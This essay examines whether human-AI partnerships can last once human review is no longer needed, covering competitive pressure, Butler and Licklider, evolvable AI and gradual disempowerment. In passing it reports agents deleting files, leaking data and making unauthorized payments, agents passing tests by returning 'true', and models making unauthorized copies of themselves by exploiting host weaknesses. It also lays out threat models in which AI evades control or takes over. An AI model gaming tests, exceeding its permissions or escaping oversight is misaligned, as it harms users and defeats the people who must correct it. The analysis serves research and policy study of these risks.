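# Whether an alliance of humans and AI can last once the human part is no longer needed

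## What the question asks and where it came from

A human-machine alliance is an ongoing arrangement in which people and AI systems work together and each supplies something the other lacks. For example, a radiologist may read mammograms beside a program that flags likely abnormalities, or a programmer may hand tasks to an AI system and approve the changes it proposes. Researchers disagree about whether such arrangements can last. Some expect competition to remove the human part because it is slow, costly and error-prone. Others expect mutual need, physical merging, or ownership and law to preserve the human part, and a few would not regret losing it. A version of this argument appeared in a New Zealand newspaper in 1863, before the computer was invented.

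### A programmer, an agent and a rival firm

An AI agent is a system, usually built on a language model, that carries out many steps towards a goal without a person directing each one. Models now work this way for long stretches, and they write most of the code at the leading AI laboratories. In a common set-up, the agent edits a program and asks the programmer for approval before it takes certain steps. The agent adds speed and volume, while the programmer has a sense of what the software is for and checks for mistakes. These mistakes can be serious. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) lists agents that silently delete files, make private data public or carry out unauthorized payments.

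If a rival firm stops requiring the approval, it saves the reviewer's hours and its agents no longer wait, but it also ships the mistakes the reviewer would have caught. Which firm does better depends on whether those mistakes cost more than the reviewer's time and the delay.

At least one company has dropped human approval. *Software Factories And The Agentic Moment* (McCarthy, 2026) describes a team at the software firm StrongDM whose rules forbid people to write or review code. Early on, the agents took shortcuts. An agent might pass a narrow test by writing code that simply returned "true". The team responded by writing scenarios, which describe what a user should be able to do, and often stored them outside the code, where agents could less easily rewrite them. A language model judged the results, and the team ran thousands of scenarios an hour against imitations of services such as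 Slack and Google Drive.

Stanford Law School's *Built by Agents, Tested by Agents, Trusted by Whom?* (2026) observes that human review has become an obstacle for this team and is no longer a safeguard, even though the team builds security infrastructure. McCarthy writes as a co-founder of the company and offers no comparison with firms that kept their reviewers. The case therefore shows that a firm can operate without a human approver, but not whether it gains by doing so. People also still work at the company, and McCarthy's measure of a healthy operation, at least $1,000 of AI usage a day for each human engineer, applies only if there are engineers.

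An alliance of humans and AI is stable if neither a member nor an outside rival can beat it by dropping the human part. A manager inside the alliance might switch off human approvals to meet a deadline, or a competitor might do the same and take its customers. Hendrycks (2023) writes more generally, in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, that mixed groups will lose to groups of AIs alone unless people add value to a group of AIs.

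Some invented figures show how the condition can stop holding. If review prevents $500 of damage a day and costs $400 in wages and delay, a firm that reviews comes out $100 a day ahead of a rival that doesn't. If a better agent then makes half as many mistakes, review prevents only $250 of damage but still costs $400, so the rival comes out $150 a day ahead, even though the reviewer is as good at the job as before. The result changes again if the law requires review or customers refuse to buy unreviewed code. Stability therefore depends on the surroundings as well as on the partners. Whether an arrangement is stable is also a separate question from whether it is good.

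### In, on and out of the loop

A person is in the loop if each action needs that person's approval, on the loop if the person watches and can intervene, and out of the loop if no person does either. These terms have long been used in the debate over autonomous weapons. Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012) sorts robotic weapons into those that fire only on a human command, those that fire while supervised by an operator who can override them, and those that select targets and fire with no human input. DiNapoli (2026), in *The End of the Loop*, uses much the same division for the US Department of Defense, with "off the loop" as another name for "out of the loop".

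*Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) replaces the image of a loop with a test of cause and effect. A person is in the loop if the process can't produce a decision without their contribution, and on the loop if it runs by default but they can stop or redirect it. An older scale of automation treats these as neighbouring steps. At level 5 the computer acts if the human approves, and at level 6 it gives the human a limited time to veto before it acts. Baum and Laux argue that the move from level 5 to level 6 gives the human a different kind of role, because if the human doesn't respond, the computer does nothing at level 5 but acts at level 6.

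One person can hold several of these positions at once. In Baum and Laux's example, a self-driving car needs its driver's confirmation to change lanes, so the driver is in the loop for that decision. The car picks its own route unless the driver overrides it, so the driver is on the loop for that one. Emergency braking happens too fast for anyone to correct in the moment, though a person may be able to set its sensitivity beforehand. Calling a whole system "human in the loop" therefore isn't very informative unless we know which decision is meant.

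A person can also be in the loop while contributing little or nothing. By Baum and Laux's definition, a mandatory sign-off puts a person in the loop however routine it has become, since nothing happens without it. Human Rights Watch, whose concern is protecting civilians, counts a weapon as fully autonomous if the operator's supervision is so limited that the weapon is effectively out of the loop. Both the required approval and the supervision behind it matter to whether an alliance lasts, and the requirement can remain after the supervision has weakened. Mitchell and colleagues describe "approval fatigue", in which programmers who face repeated requests stop paying close attention to what they approve. Their approval is still required but provides little scrutiny, so a rival gives up little by removing the step.

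In the interviews behind *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026), nearly everyone treated human approval as the current default, but many expected people to move from approving in the loop to monitoring on the loop. One interviewee, discussing the energy industry, wanted to start with people in the loop and "incrementally release the human" as confidence grew. In a defence surveillance case, however, national law rules out this shift whatever the technology can do, because it requires human responsibility for lethal decisions.

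### Three things that "eliminated" can mean

The weakest sense is removal, which means taking people out of a particular decision or task, as StrongDM did with code review. Disempowerment is people's lasting loss of influence over the economy, the state and culture, whether or not they live well. Extinction is the death of all humans. Writers on AI often slide from one to the next, but each step needs another premise.

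An argument from removal to disempowerment has to show that removals add up across society and that people lose the means of reversing them. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) stress the second condition in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*. People who routinely delegate decisions may keep the right to take them back, the option of replacing the delegate, and institutions that can rewrite the terms. If a company removes its code reviewers but its owners could restore review next Monday, the owners have lost no lasting influence. The premise that removal leads to disempowerment would hold if the owners could no longer afford to restore review, or had nobody left who could do it, and if the same were true of courts, ministries and newspapers.

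*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that humans may stop being needed as AI replaces them in many small steps, without a coordinated seizure of power.

An argument that disempowerment would lead to extinction needs a further premise about whether people could survive it. Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two kinds of economic disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people keep considerable wealth, and may even grow richer, while their share of economic influence shrinks. In absolute disempowerment, they struggle to meet basic needs, for instance because AI systems outcompete them for land, energy and raw materials. Relative disempowerment could in principle last indefinitely. Only absolute disempowerment threatens life directly, and even then extinction would require everyone to die, not just billions of people. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that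 human populations are scattered and differ in how far they depend on modern infrastructure, so a process that wrecked global institutions would need some additional mechanism to kill the survivors.

The three outcomes also need not happen in order. Sienicki and Sienicki count human misuse of AI among the possible routes to catastrophe, and misuse could cause a catastrophe even if people had not handed over their institutions. But this route has little to do with whether alliances are stable. The argument from competition reaches catastrophe only through removal and disempowerment, so it depends on the premises behind those steps.

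### Butler and Licklider

The English writer Samuel Butler wrote *Darwin Among the Machines* while living in New Zealand. It was a letter to the editor of the Press in Christchurch, dated 13 June 1863 and signed "Cellarius". Butler treated machines as a new kingdom of life, selected for their usefulness to people as plants and animals are selected by nature. He wrote that in the course of ages people would find themselves the inferior race, and would become to the machine what the horse and the dog are to man.

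Butler thought it "reasonable to suppose that the machines will treat us kindly", because they would depend on people to feed them, repair them and build their successors. In the terms set out above, the letter predicts disempowerment without extinction. Butler expected humans to survive because they and the machines would need each other.

In Butler's letter, this kindness depends on the machines' need for people. They need people entirely "until the reproductive organs of the machines have been developed", and Butler saw that people had every interest in developing them. Machinery was already helping to make machinery. He thought machines that reproduce by themselves were a very remote prospect, but he still ended the letter by calling for "war to the death" against every machine of every sort. If readers found that impossible, he added, their servitude had already begun.

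Almost a century later, the American psychologist J. C. R. Licklider wrote the most influential description of the partnership. *Man-Computer Symbiosis* (Licklider, 1960) begins with the fig tree and the insect that pollinates it. The tree cannot reproduce without the insect, and the insect cannot eat without the tree. Licklider hoped people and computers would become as closely coupled. People would set goals, form hypotheses, choose criteria, judge results and handle the rare situations that programs did not cover. Computers would do the routine work in between.

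He based this partly on a study of himself. In 1957 he tracked his working hours and found that about 85 per cent of his "thinking" time went into getting ready to think, by searching, calculating and plotting graphs. He acknowledged that one man's log is weak evidence, but it suggested that a machine could take over a large share of intellectual work, to the benefit of the person who kept the rest.

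Licklider did not expect symbiosis to be permanent. He wrote that it was "probably not the ultimate paradigm for complex technological systems", since machines might in due course outdo the brain in most of the functions then thought exclusive to it. He was willing to concede the distant future of thinking to machines alone, but expected "a fairly long interim" first, in which people and computers would make the main intellectual advances together. To estimate its length, he used an Air Force study group's prediction that machines would not do much militarily significant thinking alone before 1980. That left perhaps five years to develop the symbiosis and 15 to use it, though he added that the 15 "may be 10 or 500". He also qualified the division of labour, writing that people would set the goals "at least in the early years".

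Licklider also described a decayed partnership. In some large control systems of the 1950s, the operators mainly did what engineers had found infeasible to automate. Licklider refused to call these systems symbiotic. They had been intended to be fully automatic and had fallen short. The comparison with the fig tree and its insect is weak here, because engineers were already working on substitutes for the operator, and a fig tree cannot design a substitute for its insect.

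### Six positions and four questions

The present debate has six main positions, several of which take up a thread from Butler or Licklider.

- Competition removes people: Hendrycks expects companies and countries that hand decisions to AI to outcompete those that resist, until people have little control left.
- Institutions stop serving people they do not need: Kulveit and colleagues hold that economies, states and cultures have met human wants largely because they could not run without human participation.
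- Mutual dependence keeps the alliance: while AI systems rely on human support, behaviour that benefits people can pay off for the systems too, although Lo and Zhao (2026), in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, who start from Butler's sentence about kindness, find that this holds only under conditions that may not last.
- Merging keeps it: people can join themselves physically to the machines, the alternative, in a 2017 remark by OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman that appears in Hyperdimensional's *Humanity's Next Leap*, to being the "biological bootloader for digital intelligence", a starter program with nothing left to do once the main system is running.
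- Ownership and law keep people in charge without their labour: people could live on what they own and govern through the law, provided that they have aligned AI, meaning AI that does what the people it serves want.
- Handing over is no loss: Matthew Barnett, in a comment under Kulveit's 2025 forum post of *Gradual Disempowerment*, suggests that a gradual and peaceful decline in human power could be good from an impartial point of view, and compares it to the decline of the aristocracy in the industrial revolution.

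A person can hold more than one of these views. Someone may agree with Hendrycks about where competition leads and with Barnett that the outcome is acceptable, so the dispute is partly about facts and partly about values.

Four questions of fact divide the positions. The first is whether a human and an AI together do better than the best that either achieves alone. If they do, competition gives firms a reason to keep the person. Otherwise, the person's place needs some other support. The second is whether people are in fact dropping out of decision-making at work, since an office may keep a human step for years that looks worthless on paper, or cut a valuable one to save money. The third is whether rivals can agree to keep people in decisions even when this puts them at a disadvantage, as the law does in the defence case above. The fourth is whether people would survive once nobody needed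 them. Butler's answer relied on the machines' need for human hands, so those who rely on ownership and law need a different answer.

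## The view that competition removes the human part

The argument that competition removes people starts with AI systems becoming faster, cheaper and more accurate at some task. Eventually, the drawbacks of involving people in that task outweigh the benefits. Whoever stops involving them then gains time, money or a military advantage. Competitors who keep people involved lose ground until they either follow or fail. On this view, people can be removed without anyone wanting them gone and without the AI systems having aims of their own.

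Hendrycks illustrates the chain with a hypothetical company. Its staff begin by checking the AI's output carefully. After months or years without a correction, the company removes the checks "in the name of efficiency". It used to give detailed instructions for advertisements, but finds it can just ask for a new campaign based on past successes. The AI needs wider powers to carry out such vague assignments, so managers give it access to bank accounts, control over other AIs and the authority to hire and fire. Each step looks reasonable given the AI's record, and rivals who refuse to take it fall behind.

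Hendrycks accepts that a mixed team of humans and AIs may win at first, since varied groups often decide better than uniform ones. But he points out that adding toddlers to a jury of adults does not make it more accurate. Once AIs can do everything more efficiently without people, he argues, people become "a detriment to their evolutionary potential".

### The cost of waiting for a person

One proposal for making AI safe was to build only tool AIs, which give answers and recommendations, as a route planner does, and leave a person to decide whether to act on them. An agent AI acts by itself. The essayist Gwern, in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, argues that people who use agents will outcompete people who use tools, partly because waiting for a person to decide causes delay. Amdahl's law, a rule from computing, holds that speeding up one part of a process helps less and less, because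 the other parts come to take up most of the time.

Suppose a task consists of 9 hours of work, done by a machine no faster than a person, and 1 hour of human review. Dropping the review would cut the total from 10 hours to 9, which is hardly worth the risk. If the machine becomes 100 times faster, its part takes 0.09 hours, a little over 5 minutes, and the whole task takes 1.09 hours, 92 per cent of which is review. A rival who drops the review now finishes about 12 times faster, compared with 1.1 times before, even though the reviewer works at the same speed.

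If human review takes a share *h* of the original time and the rest becomes *s* times faster, dropping review makes the task 1 + *hs*/(1 − *h*) times faster. This gain grows without limit as *s* increases. For example, if review takes a tenth of the original time and a machine does the rest 1,000 times faster, dropping review makes the task about 112 times faster.

Gwern's own example is high-frequency trading, where programs buy and sell within fractions of a second. If a human overseer causes half the delay in each decision, improving the program can at most double the speed of the whole process. Trading firms therefore involve few people in these decisions, and when a program goes wrong, as one did at Knight Capital, people may struggle to find the fault before the losses mount.

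How much delay matters depends on what a saved hour is worth. A trading program that waits for a person misses the price it wanted, whereas a firm designing a bridge may not care whether a calculation takes five minutes or an hour. A firm with a thousand independent tasks can also hire more reviewers to work in parallel. It then loses less time but pays more in wages, and those wages become a larger share of the total cost as machine work gets cheaper. If a task costs $920 in machine work and $80 in review, review is 8 per cent of the total. If the machine work falls to $10, the same review is 89 per cent, and a rival without reviewers can do the task for a ninth of the cost.

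Gwern also expects agents to become more capable than tools. An agent can always choose only to advise, so it should match a tool where acting doesn't help. It can do better where acting does help, for instance by letting it choose which data to learn from. This assumes that the agent has enough data to learn when not to act. If Gwern is right, confining AI to advice makes it less accurate as well as slower. That is a reason to let AI act, but an agent can still act under a person's approval.

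### When a review is worth its price

The losses that reviewers prevent have to be weighed against their wages and the delay they cause. Suppose a review costs $80 and an error costs $10,000. A reviewer who lowers the error rate by one percentage point saves $100 on average, which is more than the review costs. If the AI improves until it errs only 0.2 per cent of the time, even a reviewer who catches every error saves just $20 on average, and each review loses $60. Once the AI's error rate falls below 0.8 per cent ($80 divided by $10,000), even a perfect reviewer saves less than the review costs.

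Reviewers also make mistakes. If a reviewer catches every error but spoils 0.3 per cent of the good results, at the same $10,000 each, each review saves $20 on average but does about $30 of damage. The firm would be better off without the reviewer, even an unpaid one. Gwern expects people to start doing more harm than good in this way as they lose practice, and cites chess, where teams of humans and computers began to lose games because of human mistakes as small as a misclick.

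The result changes if a few errors are enormous. Suppose that, besides its ordinary errors, the AI makes one mistake in every 100,000 tasks that costs $50 million. That adds $500 to the expected loss on each task. A reviewer who catches only a fifth of these mistakes saves $100 a task, which makes the review worth its cost again. But the firm may never find this out, because at 20,000 tasks a year the mistake happens only about once in five years. Until then, a rival without reviewers is $60 a task ahead, or $1.2 million a year, and that may be enough time for it to take the careful firm's customers. Managers who remove checks after a clean record, as in Hendrycks's story, would remove this review even though it saves more than it costs.

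Whether a reviewer is worth paying for also depends on who bears the loss. If a firm has only $5 million, a $50 million mistake costs its owners $5 million, and the victims bear the rest. The risk of such a mistake then adds only $50 to the owners' expected loss on each task, and a reviewer who catches a fifth of these mistakes saves them $10. Catching ordinary errors saves another $20, so the reviewer saves the owners $30 per task but costs $80. Compulsory insurance could make the firm take the other $45 million into account, provided that insurers charge less to firms that use reviewers.

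Such pressures have worked in aviation. Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?*, note that flying became much safer while airlines competed hard, because passengers wanted safety, regulators demanded it and failure was expensive. The Lockerbie bombing of 1988 exposed serious security failures at Pan Am, and the legal settlements that followed contributed to the airline's bankruptcy. This is good evidence that competition need not erode safety, but weaker evidence that it keeps people involved. Gwern attributes most airline accidents to human error and doubts that a human pilot still makes a flight safer. Liability gives companies a reason to keep people only as long as they help prevent accidents.

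AI systems miss some errors. A firm can replace its human reviewer with a second AI system, but the second will catch few of the errors the first misses if it has the same blind spots. Missed errors also make the figure of 0.2 per cent less reliable, because it counts only the errors that somebody noticed. If a firm relied on tests as narrow as those StrongDM's agents passed by taking shortcuts, its measured error rate would fall while its true rate stayed the same, and without human reviewers it would have one fewer way of finding out. Gwern accepts that rare disasters, legal rules and failures that hit many systems at once may slow or even stop the move to agents, but expects the competitive pressure to remain.

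### Breeding AI and selection in the open

Competition also affects which AI systems survive. Hendrycks relies on the biologist Richard Lewontin, who gave three conditions for natural selection: individuals vary, later ones resemble earlier ones, and some variants spread faster than others. AI systems can meet all three. Developers build many different systems and base new ones on old ones, and users copy those that work best.

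Selection then favours whatever helps a system spread, which may not be what its users want. A system so entangled in daily operations that nobody dares to switch it off is more likely to last than one that is easy to switch off. Hendrycks calls such behaviour selfish, meaning that it spreads the system's own information at the expense of others, with or without intent.

The evolutionary biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels made a related case in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in April 2026. They call an AI system evolvable if its components, learning rules and conditions of use can undergo Darwinian evolution. In their abstract, which appears in The Living Library's *Evolvable AI*, they distinguish a breeder scenario, in which people decide what counts as success and control which systems reproduce, from an ecosystem scenario,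 in which selection arises from an open environment and human control erodes.

Breeding is already common. Researchers improve the instructions for a language model, for instance, by generating many variants and keeping the best. The main evidence for the ecosystem scenario comes from small artificial worlds. The Brighter Side of News' *Evolvable AI could push technology into a new phase of evolution* describes Tierra, which Tom Ray designed more than 30 years ago. In it, self-copying programs competed for memory and processor time with no set goal. Parasites evolved that skipped the resource-intensive copying steps and took what they needed from their neighbours. The hosts evolved resistance, and then parasites of the parasites appeared. These programs were very simple, so selfish behaviour does not require high intelligence.

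The three researchers doubt that breeders can control AI as farmers have controlled cattle, according to HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*. They reason that breeding cows for milk doesn't make them better at escaping, but breeding AI for intelligence may make it better at deceiving the people in charge of it. Imperfect control makes matters worse, because the variants that evade it are the ones that multiply, as bacteria do when they survive an antibiotic.

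Boudry and Friederich object that Lewontin's conditions are too weak to predict selfishness. Dog breeding also meets them, yet it has produced meek and obedient dogs, because breeders killed the aggressive ones or kept them from mating. Developers, customers and regulators similarly prefer AI that is helpful and obedient. Boudry and Friederich accept that bred AI could still be dangerous, since an army could breed it to kill. They also agree with Hendrycks that AIs reproducing without human supervision could gravely endanger society.

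The dispute is partly about how much of today's AI development counts as breeding. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry point out that anyone can copy and modify an openly released model, so many users with different aims decide which versions spread. Boudry, in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, replies that crops and dog breeds also came from thousands of uncoordinated breeders, and that varied tastes among breeders make it less likely that every lineage will turn selfish. Even in the Darwin Gödel Machine, a system whose agents rewrite their own code, an agent's chance of producing offspring depends largely on its scores on coding tests that people chose.

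Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026), in *Reply to Boudry*, answer that breeders can judge a complex AI only by testing its behaviour, which may miss rare catastrophic failures. They also cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit prompting, and others in which models exploited weaknesses in host computers to make unauthorized copies. They grant that this ability did not evolve, but it could allow uncontrolled evolution to begin.

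Boudry describes the present better, because people still choose most of what spreads. But the experiments on self-copying make the present a poor guide to how long people will keep choosing. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, suggest tracking the change by checking whether a system can create copies of itself, pass on its modifications, generate new variants and reach outside resources such as cloud computers. They would also check what pressures decide which variants persist.

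People can lose their place in either scenario. A firm may drop its human reviewers because its AI is obedient and reliable, so the obedient AI that Boudry and Friederich describe could displace people faster than unruly AI would. In the ecosystem scenario, people also no longer decide which AI systems get copied.

### How far competition reaches

We can also use Lewontin's conditions to test the claim about people. The practice that varies is whether firms, armies and ministries require a human step. Some must drop the step while others keep it, and the choice must persist or be copied. It must also affect which organizations survive, and the argument is often weak on this point. A review that adds $80 to a $1,000 job may matter less than a firm's reputation or location, and a land registry has no rival that could take its work. But selection can strengthen as machine work gets cheaper,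 because the reviewer's share of the bill grows, as the example about wages showed.

Firms and states can also change the rules. If a law requires human review everywhere, no firm can gain a legal advantage by dropping it. Hendrycks wants governments to regulate AI as they regulate aviation, where US authorities approve new aircraft before they enter service and deaths in commercial flying fell by 95 per cent over 20 years. Rules would still differ between countries under a national law, so Hendrycks also calls for rival states to cooperate.

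People can also stop checking every task without leaving the operation altogether. A firm can have a person check one task in a hundred, which cuts the average cost of review from $80 to 80 cents a task. The person will miss most single disasters but may notice a recurring fault. Hendrycks expects competition to eventually remove people from strategic decisions too, including those of chief executives and politicians. It is harder to calculate whether human review is worth its cost for those decisions. An error that loses somebody $10,000 has a clear cost, but a decision about what a company is for has no error rate until somebody settles what counts as a mistake.

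Losing a task to a machine is not the same as dying. An organism that loses the competition in biology leaves fewer descendants, whereas a reviewer whose firm drops review loses a job, and the practice of reviewing dies out. Hendrycks treats automation as a sign that natural selection favours AIs over humans, but automation measures who does the work, not who survives. Hendrycks allows that AIs may be what survives, but describes an outcome in which people become "a displaced, second-class species", which is disempowerment rather than extinction.

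Extinction would first require what Kulveit and colleagues call absolute disempowerment. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research describes one way this could happen: an AI system that copies itself efficiently will sooner or later divert resources vital to human survival. That could happen if AI systems reproduced outside human control, but it does not follow from a firm's decision to stop paying for reviews. Boudry doubts that even uncontrolled AI would drive humans to extinction, since parasites rarely do this to their hosts, but concedes that early humans did wipe out several species of large animals.

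## The view that institutions may stop serving people they do not need

A reviewer who loses a task to a machine still has a vote, some savings and the protection of the courts. Kulveit and colleagues argue that these could lose their force too. In their view, economies, states and cultures have served people fairly well largely because they needed people's labour, thought and consent. If AI supplies the labour and thought and makes consent less necessary, these institutions could keep running while doing less and less for people.

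Institutions could stop serving people they do not need even if every AI system were obedient. An obedient AI that works for a company pursues the company's aims, including its aims in parliament. Kulveit and colleagues therefore think that getting each AI system to do what its designers intend is not enough to prevent this.

### Choosing and being needed

People control institutions explicitly when they vote, strike, boycott a company or decide what to read. They also have implicit control because the institutions depend on them. A café owner who wants staff has to offer wages they will accept, and a government that relies on income tax has to leave people able to earn. Kulveit and colleagues think people overlook implicit control because nobody has ever seen a society without it.

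David Duvenaud, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto and one of the paper's co-authors, told Wiblin in August 2025 that "life can only get so bad when you're needed". He attributes democracy to this need. On this account, countries where ordinary people had schooling and a say in politics could outproduce and outfight those where they did not.

Being needed has often failed to protect people, however. Plantation owners needed the people they enslaved. Workers gain influence from being useful only if they can refuse to work, and force or law can take that option away. Modern states also support many people whose work they don't need, such as pensioners, though pensioners vote and most workers expect to become pensioners themselves. Kulveit and colleagues accept that institutions have done abhorrent things while depending on people. They argue only that a society that failed to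 meet basic human needs eventually collapsed because it ran on humans, a limit that AI could remove.

### The economy, the state and culture

In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of economic output, and labour has received about 60 per cent of output for more than a century. People control the economy explicitly through actions such as striking, boycotting and preferring employers whose aims they share, and implicitly by earning and spending. Farmers, hauliers and baristas supply a stranger with coffee because the stranger has money, which comes mainly from doing useful work for others.

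AI weakens the control people have as workers and as consumers. A strike costs an employer little if software can do the strikers' work, and an industry that people refuse to work in on moral grounds can use AI instead. As wages shrink, people have less to spend unless they own part of the machines or the state redistributes the profits. Producers then have less reason to care what those people want. Earlier machines took over narrow tasks, and people moved to harder ones. A calculator did the arithmetic, but a person still had to decide which sum to do. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to take over that judgement as well.

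Employers may also replace people before AI does the work better. They have to pay minimum wages, payroll taxes and safety compliance costs for human workers, but few similar costs for AI. If people expect AI to do accountants' work in ten years, students have little reason to train as accountants, and firms have little reason to pay for the training. This leaves fewer good accountants, which makes the switch to AI more likely.

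Citizens control the state explicitly by voting, protesting and going to court. Their implicit control comes from the state's need for taxpayers, soldiers, police and clerks. A ruler who orders troops to fire on a crowd has to consider that the troops may refuse. A government that taxes AI profits, keeps order with autonomous systems and runs its offices on software has much less to fear from people who stop paying, serving or obeying. Elections could continue, but officials would lose several other reasons to listen to citizens.

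People shape culture explicitly by choosing what to read, teach and repeat. They also shape it implicitly, because until recently ideas could spread only through human minds, so beliefs that ruined their believers tended to die out. The Shakers, a Christian sect that required celibacy, have almost disappeared. AI systems can now write stories, recommend them and respond to them, so an idea could spread from machine to machine even if it harmed people. But as long as people pay for culture, a story that nobody enjoys earns nothing. Whether people lose control over culture therefore depends partly on whether they lose the wages they use to pay for it.

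AI may also worsen faults that institutions already have, as Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) warn in *Position*, a shorter version of the argument, written for a machine-learning conference. If a news site makes money from outrage, an AI editor could find more effective ways to provoke it.

### From a company's profit to the law

Kulveit and colleagues argue that people can't count on voting to make the state protect their place in the economy, because a loss of human influence in one domain speeds up losses in the others.

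In an invented example, a haulage company employs 10,000 people at $60,000 each and replaces 8,000 of them with AI that costs $80 million a year. This saves $480 million in wages and raises annual profit by $400 million. The company spends 1 per cent of the extra profit, or $4 million a year, on lobbying. If the 8,000 employees each paid $600 a year in union dues, the union that might have opposed the company loses $4.8 million a year.

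Parliament then debates a bill that would require a person to approve dismissals and safety decisions. The company's lobbyists win an exemption for AI systems that meet a technical standard. Its rivals can now use the exemption to replace their own staff, and they gain profits to spend on lobbying.

The source of tax revenue changes too. If each of the 8,000 employees paid $10,000 in income tax, the government loses $80 million. A 20 per cent tax on the company's extra profit makes up the loss, but the money now comes from one company instead of 8,000 voters. Ministers have more reason to keep the company happy and less reason to pay for the schools and roads that help people work. The government therefore depends less on the former employees at the same time as they come to need state benefits to replace their wages.

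This chain can break, because the 8,000 can still vote and greatly outnumber the company's directors. Kulveit and colleagues cite the tobacco industry as a case of economic power influencing law and public opinion, but many countries restricted smoking anyway, with the help of human doctors, judges and civil servants. The example shows that money can delay a law for decades without blocking it permanently, at least while people still staff hospitals, courts and ministries.

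### What oil states show

Some governments already get much of their money from a resource such as oil rather than from their citizens' work. Political scientists call these countries rentier states. Their rulers can pay soldiers and officials from that income, tax people lightly and owe them little in return. Kulveit and colleagues treat such states as a partial precedent. The comparison is central to Drago and Laine's *The intelligence curse* (2025), which predicts that AI able to replace workers will give governments and companies the same incentives to neglect people.

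Researchers have argued for years about whether oil does this. *What Have We Learned about the Resource Curse?* (Ross 2015) counts hundreds of studies since 2001 on whether natural resources harm politics. Ross's earlier review, *The Politics of the Resource Curse* (2013), reports robust evidence that petroleum makes authoritarian regimes last longer and increases some types of corruption.

Haber and Menaldo (2011), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, object that many studies compare countries that differ in more than oil. A country might have weak courts and a powerful ruler for reasons that long predate its oil industry. They followed countries over time, using data from 1800 onwards, and found no resource curse. Andersen and Ross (2012) re-examined the same data in *The Big Oil Change* and concluded that Haber and Menaldo might be right about the period before the 1970s,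 but that oil has clearly hindered transitions to democracy since about 1980. In the 1970s, governments in developing countries captured oil income that had previously gone to foreign companies.

That timing supports the mechanism behind the comparison, because oil did the damage only once rulers controlled the money from it. It also suggests that the political effect of AI will depend on who collects the profits.

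The comparison is weaker for established democracies. Evidence that oil helps autocrats stay in power does not show that it turns democracies into autocracies, which is closer to what Kulveit and colleagues fear. Norway had decades of stable democracy and a capable civil service before it found oil, and it remains a democracy, so income that doesn't depend on citizens' labour evidently does not always end democracy.

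But Norway is only a partial test of the argument. Norwegians still pay income tax, staff the ministries, serve in the army and drive the buses. Oil reduced the state's need for their money, but hardly reduced its need for their work. AI could reduce both needs. Oil also runs out, which gives a government some reason to educate people for other industries, whereas AI will probably keep improving.

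Rulers with oil money have also varied widely in how they treat their people. Oman and Equatorial Guinea had similar resource income per head, and neither was a democracy. In Oman, deaths among young children fell from 159 per 1,000 births in 1971 to 9 in 2010, when Equatorial Guinea's rate was still 109. One explanation is that rulers who face a credible threat of revolt buy support with clinics and schools. If so, good treatment depends on people's ability to threaten the ruler, and AI might weaken that ability too.

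### Living well without influence

Omanis gained much better healthcare without gaining control of the state. Kulveit and colleagues use the term "relative disempowerment" for a similar outcome for much of humanity. People might receive dividends or a basic income while AI systems direct a growing share of the economy towards their own purposes. A state might provide excellent services under laws too complex for its citizens to understand. Kulveit and colleagues regard even this as an enormous loss, because people could no longer choose how to use society's resources.

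Absolute disempowerment, in which people struggle to meet basic needs, could have causes besides competition for land and energy. Suppliers might stop maintaining the infrastructure that people rely on, and a state with no use for its citizens might stop protecting them.

Duvenaud expects people to live comfortably at first, perhaps for a long time, and to face hardship only after the machine economy has grown enough to make land or power scarce. But Duvenaud admits he has no "slam-dunk story" for why people who own the machines would not keep a small income forever. The move from relative to absolute disempowerment is therefore less certain than the loss of influence that comes before it.

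Kulveit and colleagues want to slow the process and would start by measuring it, for instance by tracking labour's share of income and the share of major corporate decisions that AI makes. They suggest requiring human oversight of critical decisions, restricting AI systems' ownership of assets, and taxing AI revenue to support human participation. They also want faster and more representative democratic processes, along with AI delegates that could argue for people's interests.

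They consider most of these measures stopgaps. Each has drawbacks, and a company or country that adopts one may lose ground to others that don't. They write in their summary that "no one has a concrete plausible plan" for stopping gradual disempowerment. They call for research into how to keep a whole civilization serving people, which is a different problem from making a single AI system obedient.

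### Losing the skill to take decisions back

The right to reclaim decisions is of little use to an office if nobody there can still make them. *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance* (Sahoo, 2026) describes how governments might reach that point after the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most human mental work.

Sahoo's account begins with AI systems that rank problems by how much attention they attract. Officials rush to deal with visible crises and postpone slower dangers, such as a weakening financial system. Analysts who work on prevention move to emergency work or leave. The government then has fewer people who can question the AI's recommendations, so it delegates more decisions to the AI, and the remaining people get less practice. Meanwhile, the AI keeps pursuing the values its designers gave it, even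 after the public's values have changed.

Sahoo turns the loss of skill into an equation:

next year's capacity = this year's capacity × (1 − 0.08*D* − 0.09*U*)

Capacity is the ability of people in an institution to challenge and change AI recommendations. *D* is the share of decisions the institution delegates to AI, and *U* is 1 if the capacity goes unused and 0 otherwise. An agency that delegates everything and never uses its staff's judgement loses 17 per cent of its capacity each year, and more than half within four years. With these values, Sahoo estimates that institutions would pass a point of no return after 15 to 20 years, beyond which rebuilding human expertise would cost more than they are willing to spend while AI is doing the work. Other plausible values give a range of 8 to 50 years.

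The model supports this conclusion less than Sahoo suggests. The equation has no term for hiring or training, so capacity can stay level or fall, but never rise. Any steady delegation will eventually push capacity below any threshold in this equation, whatever the rates, so finding a point of no return under slow, medium and fast decline is less reassuring than Sahoo implies.

Sahoo's historical test also has problems. Sahoo reports that US federal spending on prevention fell from $150 billion in 2007 to $92 billion in 2024, or from 86 to 52 per cent of all federal spending. Those percentages cannot be right, because federal spending runs to trillions of dollars. Even if prevention spending did fall, most of the period came before capable AI, so the fall would mainly show how governments respond to crises.

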